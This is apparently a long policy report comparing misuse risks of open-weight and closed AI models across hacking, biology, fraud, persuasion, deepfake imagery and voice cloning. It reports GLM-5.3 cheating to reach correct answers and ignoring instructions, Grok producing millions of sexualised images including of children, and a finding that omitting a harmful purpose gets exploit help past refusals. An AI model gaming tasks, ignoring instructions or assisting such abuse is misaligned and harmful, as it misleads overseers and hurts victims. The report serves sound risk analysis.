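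CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used different tests and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, but found it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both findings can be true because Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and closed models improved sharply in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out.

The difference shows most clearly on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a faulty version of the software and the patch that repairs it, then tries to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. This skill is useful to criminals even though the flaws are already known, because many people take weeks to install a public patch.

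The British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. According to AISI, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in.

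Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a score can make a model look closer to producing a working attack than it is.

### GLM-5.3 and the results that seem to conflict

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. The table compares it and its predecessors with closed models.

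| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by CAISI | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Final stage of ExploitBench, run by UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones, run by UK AISI / CAISI | GLM-5.2: step 11; Kimi K3: step 17 | Best US models: step 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, run by Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54% | Mythos 5: 78%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 77% |
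| Exploit attempts, run by Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 succeeded | Mythos Preview: 56 succeeded |

In the Anthropic study by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to Mythos Preview. The difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Both success rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, ten attempts would give a 73% chance of at least one success with GLM-5.3 and 77% with Mythos Preview.

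Anthropic has an interest in showing that an unrestricted rival is dangerous, and Z.ai has an interest in advertising a capable model, so both might overstate what GLM-5.3 can do. But independent testers broadly support them. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop exploits more than twice that of its predecessor. Z.ai's own scores rose by a similar factor, from 24% to 54%.

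The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, reported under the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), it repeatedly ignored instructions. An agent that ignores its instructions may also cause problems for criminals, particularly those who want to stay unnoticed.

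GLM-5.3 was close to one leading closed model, Mythos Preview from April, but far behind another, Mythos 5 from June. It came four months after Mythos Preview, which fits the short end of AISI's range. AISI had warned that its July results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the April jump, but GLM-5.3 largely repeated it at writing exploits.

The type of skill also matters, because a model can lead at finding software flaws and still trail at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger flaws in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. But making a program crash falls far short of breaking into it. Noze's post *GLM-5.3* notes that the CyberGym researchers started with 759 crashes and, after checking them by hand, confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

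*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. This doubled the model's ExploitBench score, although Z.ai had not set out to do so. The weights that CAISI tested in July could therefore become much more dangerous with further training, a risk that testing only the published version would miss. Z.ai used AI agents to build large numbers of practice environments for the training, so few criminals could reproduce it, but a government might.

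### Skill and willingness

Most of these comparisons deliberately leave out an important advantage of closed models, their outer safeguards. CAISI switched off those safeguards on the American models in its capability tests to measure the most the models could do, but the public gets versions with them on.

SaferAI's comparison, which The Next Web covered in August 2026, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An attacker who doesn't know how to get past Opus 4.7's safeguards may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

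CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. The requests in that test stated a clearly harmful purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state such a purpose, the model never refused. The two organisations' findings are therefore compatible, and a criminal could get substantial help by leaving the harmful purpose out of the request.

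Closed models also differ widely. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair these weaknesses, which Z.ai cannot do for downloaded copies of its models.

### Have attacks followed?

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued in "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Others had made a similar argument about GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI noted had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests without causing a catastrophe. That example is weaker evidence about open weights, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5 and block its users.

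Later in October, a wave of critical software flaws became public, including some in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. People called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert described it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautioned that the industry has a long history of such thefts.

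These events weaken the argument that nothing has happened, but they don't show that open models were responsible. People often report software flaws so that others can fix them, so more disclosures may mean that defenders are using AI well. Lambert's best guess was that efforts to repair software had accelerated, and he took reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

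Attacks are also hard to trace to a model. Investigators may recover a malicious program, the addresses it contacted and a record of the intruder's commands, but different models can write very similar code, and so can people. If the program sends requests to a hosted model, it may contain a key that leads investigators to the provider, whose logs can show what the attacker asked for. If the attacker runs the model on their own computer, no provider has logs of the requests. Many victims also discover a break-in late or keep the details private.

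The best-documented attacks therefore tend to involve closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two accounts from Anthropic, one of them about an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic could write them because the attackers used its service. Saxe expects criminals to use private models in much the same way, directing teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them. If they did, no provider could publish a report.

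Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can block them. The cases that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 show that some attackers use closed models anyway, perhaps because these models are better or because stolen keys give free access.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That seems a reasonable basis for preparing defences, which will be useful whichever model an attacker chooses, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm any particular release has caused.

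### Biology: knowledge and laboratory work

Making a biological weapon requires physical work that a text model can describe but not perform. The most useful experiments therefore compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent the summer of 2025 attempting tasks that together resembled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

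This was roughly four people against five, so the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit.

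*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much bigger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on several tests they did better than experts who had no model. The most likely explanation is that models are good at supplying and explaining information, while laboratory work also requires practice and manual skill. Together, the two studies suggest that lack of knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle, though neither shows that a novice could make a weapon.

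Neither of these studies compared open models with closed ones, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give some indirect evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, compared with 93% for Mythos Preview and 96% for GPT-5.5. This gap in scientific knowledge was much smaller than the gap in writing exploits, although exam questions are a poor test of practical laboratory skill.

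The models differed more in how they handled sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detail may have been wrong. A novice might not notice and could waste months on a wrong answer.

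The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its weak result is not good evidence about today's open models. People can now download GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and which is probably more capable than the models in the trial.

With hacking, a lack of known attacks is mildly reassuring, because attempts are common. Very few people try to make biological weapons, and one success could kill a great many, so years without an attack would be much less reassuring. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, might occur, to make the discussion easier to test. Developers and governments can use such predictions to look for weak points and fix them before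 an attack.

### Fraud and political persuasion

A criminal group that wants to trick employees into giving up their passwords needs much less from a model. It needs fluent, believable emails that mention something about each recipient, and models could write those years ago.

Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An AI system researched people online and wrote them personalised emails. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in a generic email. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the models of 2024 were already good enough to research targets and write phishing emails.

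Writing the emails is also cheap. At GLM-5.3's launch price, 10,000 emails of 300 tokens each would cost about $13, and a small model on a laptop would cost even less. A better model therefore can't save the group much money on writing. The group would still face the harder steps, such as getting past spam filters and moving the stolen money.

Keeping a new model's weights private does little to prevent ordinary email fraud, because fraudsters can use an older open model. Hacking and fraud differ most in how much a delay in open release protects people. Software companies can use a delay of several months to fix flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit, but there is no comparable repair for people's tendency to trust a convincing message.

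Newer models may still make some frauds worse. An agent could research thousands of targets, keep up a conversation with each for weeks and decide when to ask for money. This would matter most for romance and investment scams, which currently take a lot of human labour. Saxe observes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without revolutionising attackers' methods. That is some evidence against a sudden change, but victims can't tell whether a model wrote a well-written email.

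*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with almost 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. With such training, a small open-weight version of Llama 3.1 was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate.

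A propagandist could therefore get more from fine-tuning an old open model than from access to a new closed one. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, while real propagandists first have to get people's attention. The French advertising agency that used Claude to fill fake news sites found few real readers for most of its articles. Social media companies can limit that kind of campaign by removing fake accounts, whichever model wrote the posts.

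## Images and video: when the output is the harm

A fake sexual picture of a real person can do harm as soon as it is shared, whereas a fraudulent email does no harm until somebody believes it, and even then the fraudster has to get hold of the money. Whoever makes the picture can send it to the victim's classmates within seconds, without any further skill. It doesn't have to fool anyone, because a nude that everybody knows to be fake can still humiliate the person it shows.

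The harm is less obvious when the maker of an image never shows it to anyone. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images online, rejects the claims that wholly synthetic abuse images have no victim and that they might give offenders a safe substitute. Its analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place. Offenders have also trained models on photographs of real abuse. Some of these models reproduce the likeness of a woman IWF calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and whose abuse ended when she was eight.

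The evidence on substitution is weaker. The IWF knows of no evidence that synthetic images reduce offending, and it cites a Finnish survey in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children. But the survey concerned CSAM in general, and self-reports can't establish that viewing it caused those thoughts.

### Small models are enough

The models people misuse in this way are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, has about a billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs' Flux.1, from August 2024, has about 12 billion. A good home computer can run either, and both are too small to be covered by NIST's draft guidance on misuse.

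A threshold based on general ability would also miss both models. Neither can write a program or answer a question about viruses, so the biology and hacking tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before release would raise no concerns about either.

The people who misuse these models often have little skill. In 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) spread through Telegram groups in South Korea, affecting the military and more than 200 schools and universities. According to IWF, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures.

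The Spanish pictures came from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Someone with technical knowledge builds the app, perhaps around an open model, and customers only have to upload a picture. Some of these apps can now also make a sexual video of anyone who has a photograph online, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes.

### What people have built on open models

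As early as 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory and colleagues traced most computer-generated CSAM to the open model Stable Diffusion and its descendants. That December, Thiel reported that LAION-5B, the huge collection of web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, included links to CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed that more than 1,000 of the linked images were CSAM. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

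This finding is now mostly of historical interest. Cleaning the collection could not change models already trained on it, and IWF attributes the recent growth in AI-made CSAM largely to fine-tuning, in which offenders supply the training material themselves. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) also treats the open image models of 2021 and 2022 as the turning point, because they made this kind of misuse possible for people without technical expertise.

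*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most thorough count of what people have since built on these models. It covers "variants", which are versions of an image model fine-tuned for a particular purpose, such as portraying one person. Most are small add-on files that work with the original model. Making one takes a home computer and a modest number of photographs, so almost anyone with a social media account could become a target.

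Researchers found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Uploaders use the tag for real people, but apply it loosely. More than 1,000 of the variants also had an Instagram tag, and one portrayed someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

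The researchers then sorted 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 portrayed identifiable people, 96% of them women. Deepfake variants made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion group and 29% of the Flux group. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants also jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. A better base model therefore seems to have made the problem worse, even though older models were still available.

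These figures are counts of tools. Nobody knows how many pictures people made with them, and one download might lead to thousands of intimate images or to none. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, since Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages.

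The count also leaves out anything people share privately, which matters most for CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues found no public variants for photorealistic images of children. But in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum, some of which imitated identified victims.

### IWF's count of AI-made abuse images

IWF also counts the images and videos themselves. In the first half of 2026, it assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

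| Period | Illegal AI still images | Illegal AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the half-year figures |

The figure for still images in 2024 follows from IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. Compared with that figure, 2025 was a low year for still images, which makes the latest rise look less steep. Some offenders had probably moved to video. IWF's analysts noticed this shift after developers released several open video models in 2025, though IWF doesn't record it systematically. The AI videos also tended to be more severe, with 65% falling into the worst category in British law, compared with 43% of the other illegal videos IWF saw that year.

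IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated material is still a fairly small part of all the CSAM it acts on. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many children they depict. But the rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to dismiss as a change in where analysts look.

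The rise in video also affects marginal risk. By 2025, several open models could already produce fake still images, so a new one added risk only through its better quality. The first good open video models had no comparable predecessors. A developer that compares a new video model with existing image models, because both produce "visual content", will underestimate the risk the release adds.

The IWF believes open models remain offenders' preferred tool for making CSAM because they run offline and nobody moderates them. Dark web forums warn against hosted generators, and some ban people who try to use one, because the company's records could identify them. Hosting a model therefore deters misuse by this group. One of the services the forums warn against is Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's xAI, but in January 2026 it became clear that a great many other people were not deterred from misusing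 it.

### Grok: a hosted model without enough safeguards

People can use xAI's chatbot Grok inside the social network X. After X launched a new image feature on 29 December 2025, users began using Grok to undress people in photographs, and the results appeared on X. In one case Grok turned a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Of these sexualised images, 101 in the sample appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total, though sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

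Not all of the 3 million images were NCII. CCDH's count included pictures of people in swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts, the original photographs or whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may have shown invented people. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If even one in ten of those showed a real woman without her consent, that would be 180,000 images.

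Anyone determined to make such pictures could already have done so with an open model. Grok mainly increased the number of people who tried, because most users of X would never have installed an image generator but could type a request. It also published the resulting pictures on a large social network.

X responded on 9 January by limiting the feature to paying users, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed it as open in October. On 14 January X introduced measures to stop people from editing photographs into explicit images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation,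 and the UK's data protection regulator began another, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images.

The changes in January didn't solve the problem. The separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images after X restricted the feature. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. Ofcom disclosed further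 restrictions on Grok in October, nine months after it opened the case, but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

This is strong evidence that hosting a model is not in itself a safeguard. Hosting lets a company check requests and outputs, but the company still has to do so. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of a government order in June 2026. X took 11 days to limit its image feature to paying users and another five to restrict the editing of photographs, although anyone who used the site could see the misuse.

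But because the model was hosted, there was a company to put under pressure. Regulators knew whom to investigate, and X could change the service for every user at once. Ofcom could also check the result itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to test Grok on X in February and March with their own accounts. If xAI had published the image model's weights instead, it could have done very little about the copies.

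That pressure has limits. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that British law restricted what the regulator could do about standalone chatbots. X is also easier to pressure because it has a famous owner, advertisers and a place in the main app stores. A nudify app may have none of these. It is a hosted service too, but its operator wants the misuse and, if anonymous, can reopen under another name.

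### Which image safeguards survive a download?

Some safeguards for images have no close equivalent for text. The table compares how they work on a responsible hosted service and on an open model.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual images, or images of children, from the training data | Limits what the model can produce | Still present at first, but fine-tuning can undo it |
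| Checking finished images with a classifier | Can block a picture before the user receives it | The user can leave the classifier out |
| Limits on editing photographs of real people | The provider can refuse the edit | The user can leave the limits out |
| Matching against known images | Catches later copies on sites that check | Works just as well, because it doesn't depend on the model |
| Removing harmful variants from sharing sites | Seldom needed, because the provider controls the model | Makes variants harder to find, but existing copies still work |

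An image model can combine things it learned separately. If it has learned what children look like and what adult sexual images look like, it may be able to produce CSAM even though its training data contained none. A developer therefore needs to remove either the adult sexual images or the images of children, as well as any known abuse images. Removing the sexual images usually limits the model's legitimate uses less, because a general-purpose generator that cannot draw children would be no use for tasks such as illustrating a school textbook.

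Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Many users disliked the new version and kept using the old one. More than two years after Stable Diffusion 2 came out, Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 3 million times a month.

Filtering also seems to offer less protection for images than for biology, where an attacker may struggle to find good training data. Someone who wants fake nudes of a former partner probably already has photographs of her. Other people have also restored the sexual content in variants of the models. About 4% of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues sorted openly advertised it. Filtering may still stop people who use a model without modifying it.

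A classifier can detect nudity in a finished image fairly well, but it cannot determine whether the person shown is real or has consented. Age is also difficult to judge, because some adults look young. A cautious provider can avoid these questions by blocking every realistic sexual image, but it will then refuse some adults who want pictures of themselves or of invented people. The case for a blanket rule is stronger for photo editing, because the uploaded photograph usually shows a real person and the provider cannot verify a claim that the person consented.

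Matching finds copies of pictures that analysts have already assessed. A program reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of those assessed pictures. The better systems still find a match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. A newly generated image isn't on any list, so matching misses it. IWF adds realistic AI images to its list once it has assessed them, which helps a victim whose picture keeps reappearing but does little against somebody who keeps generating new ones.

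Matching also requires somebody to report the picture. Report Remove, a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may not have involved AI. For matching to work, websites also have to check what their users upload. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

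Sites that share models can remove harmful variants, and the record suggests that this works when they try. By the time of the Oxford study, Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for CSAM and was removing five to ten more a month. The researchers found no public variants for photorealistic images of children, which is consistent with those efforts. Civitai had much looser rules for models of adults. It allowed models of real people as long as the example pictures were tame, and it hosted about 1,900 of the deepfake variants in the hand-sorted group. Hugging Face, whose rules forbid content published without the consent of the people it represents, hosted about 200.

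In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Banning the busiest uploaders might slow the reposting, since one user had posted 975 of the variants on Civitai. But the files are small, work offline and pass easily between private groups, so IWF considers them very hard to eradicate. Removal mostly protects people from casual abusers, who would have to work harder to find files that a simple search once turned up. That protection still matters a good deal, because much of this abuse comes from teenagers and others with no technical skill.

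### Political fakes and false evidence

A political deepfake, like a fraudulent email, usually works only if people believe it, so others have a chance to respond. A denial does much less for a victim of NCII, such as a fake nude. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta took the video down from Facebook, her campaign denied the story, and she won easily.

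Provenance marks are more useful here too, since viewers mainly need to know whether a picture is real. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a fake photograph of his arrest spread online. Wired reported that Google's detection tool found the company's invisible watermark in it. The watermark was there because the picture had passed through one of Google's services. Someone using a downloaded model could have left it out. The tool would then have found nothing, and some people might have taken that as proof that the photograph was real.

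Courts face a similar problem, though they have more time and can demand to know where a recording came from. In September 2025, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness.

AI-generated imagery also makes real evidence easier to deny. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated and show no real child. An offender can make this claim without using a model, so restricting access to image generators will not prevent it. Investigators have to answer it with other evidence, such as the original file, the device that recorded it or the identity of the child.

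## Audio: cloned voices and live calls

Voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, is especially dangerous in live calls because the listener has little time to check. Someone who answers a call from what sounds like a crying relative may have a minute or two to decide whether to send money, whereas someone who sees a suspicious photograph online can look at it again, search for the original or wait for a denial.

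### How cloning works

A voice-cloning system turns a recording of a person into a set of numbers that capture how they sound, including their pitch and accent. With text-to-speech, the user types the words and the system generates speech in the cloned voice. With voice conversion, another person speaks the words and the system changes that speaker's voice to the cloned one.

The recording used to clone a voice can be very short. OpenAI asks for 10 to 60 seconds, of which only five need to be speech. Many people have posted more than that on social media.

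Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) describes a family of openly released speech models built on a language model. The language model predicts the next piece of sound, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text, and a second component fills in the acoustic detail. Each second of speech takes only 7.5 pieces, so the model can process 90 minutes of speech, or about 40,500 pieces, together. A small version for live use starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text.

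Newer systems can also hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Criminals could use such a model to make scam calls without human callers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites ViKing, an experimental system that connected a language model to a speech generator and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

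### What changes on the telephone

Traditional phone lines carry only a narrow range of frequencies, and mobile networks compress speech, so even real voices sound slightly unnatural on a call. This helps hide the flaws in a clone. A label attached to an audio file never reaches the listener, because the call transmits only the sound.

A call also has only one listener, whereas thousands of people may see a fake picture on a social network, and any of them can report it. The caller can adapt to the listener's doubts. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls even though they were suspicious. Phone companies could scan every call for cloned voices, but that would mean monitoring everyone's private conversations.

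Cloned voices can fool machines as well. Some banks verify a caller's identity with software that checks whether the voice is close enough to a stored recording. Tang and Groh (2026) argue in *VIPBench* that software trained only to recognise speakers would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would reject. They did not test a bank's system, but clones are designed to match the features such software measures.

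### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners could tell if a voice belonged to a particular person and if it was a real human voice. They used clones of 220 people, made with the commercial service ElevenLabs.

In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

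Tang and Groh got a less alarming result from 1,290 listeners, who judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41% of responses. But the listeners gave the same answer for 31% of pairs in which both recordings were real and came from one speaker, so the clones did only ten percentage points worse. The real recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice can vary a lot, and most of the listeners could not name the speaker. A mother would know her son's voice much better, but she might also excuse some oddness if he seemed to be calling from a hospital.

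Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, so a listener's impression is weak evidence. If an urgent call is equally likely to be real or fake, the chance that it is fake rises only to 65% when the voice sounds artificial and falls only to 37% when it sounds real.

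People seem to have become more suspicious since 2021 without getting better at spotting fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgments from 1,768 players of an online game that used fake speech from 138 systems. Players identified 71% of the fakes, compared with 73% in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. This distrust could do harm if someone hangs up on a relative who really is in trouble.

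The 71% is also an average over old and new systems. Players caught only 61% of fakes from commercial services, which are easy for criminals to use. They were also listening for fakes, unlike most people answering the phone. Müller has a tie to Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

Bhatti and colleagues came closer to a real scam by using scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The experiment used just two AI voices and two human speakers, and none of the voices was a clone, so the result may not apply to other voices, including clones. Many listeners took pauses and words like "um" as signs of a human, but the researchers had written these into the AI voices' scripts too.

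Practice helps people spot AI voices only a little, at best. Players in Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, though the rise may reflect weaker players stopping sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Teaching the public to listen for clones is therefore unlikely to prevent much fraud.

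### Known cases and reported losses

The best-known political case took little money or skill. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million, and the phone company that carried them was fined $1 million.

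Fake recordings can also harm someone without a phone call. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes one in which a Maryland high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He was placed on leave, and police guarded his home after threats against him and his family. Cloned voices can also appear in video calls. Müller and Choong cite a case in which a finance worker paid thieves $25 million after a call with a fake chief financial officer.

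Official figures give only a rough idea of how common such crimes are. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, and some of them used cloned voices of celebrities or executives. Victims of "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, reported losing just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses and less than 0.03% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime.

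The true figure for cloned voices could be much higher. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, as PPC Land explains, and a victim who never noticed the clone won't mention it. The count may also include some scams that didn't use AI, because a person fooled by a human impersonator might later blame AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received over a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of more than $3.5 billion, but that covers all methods of impersonation. None of these figures measures how much of the fraud would have failed without a cloned voice.

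### Voice Engine: from preset voices to vetted cloning

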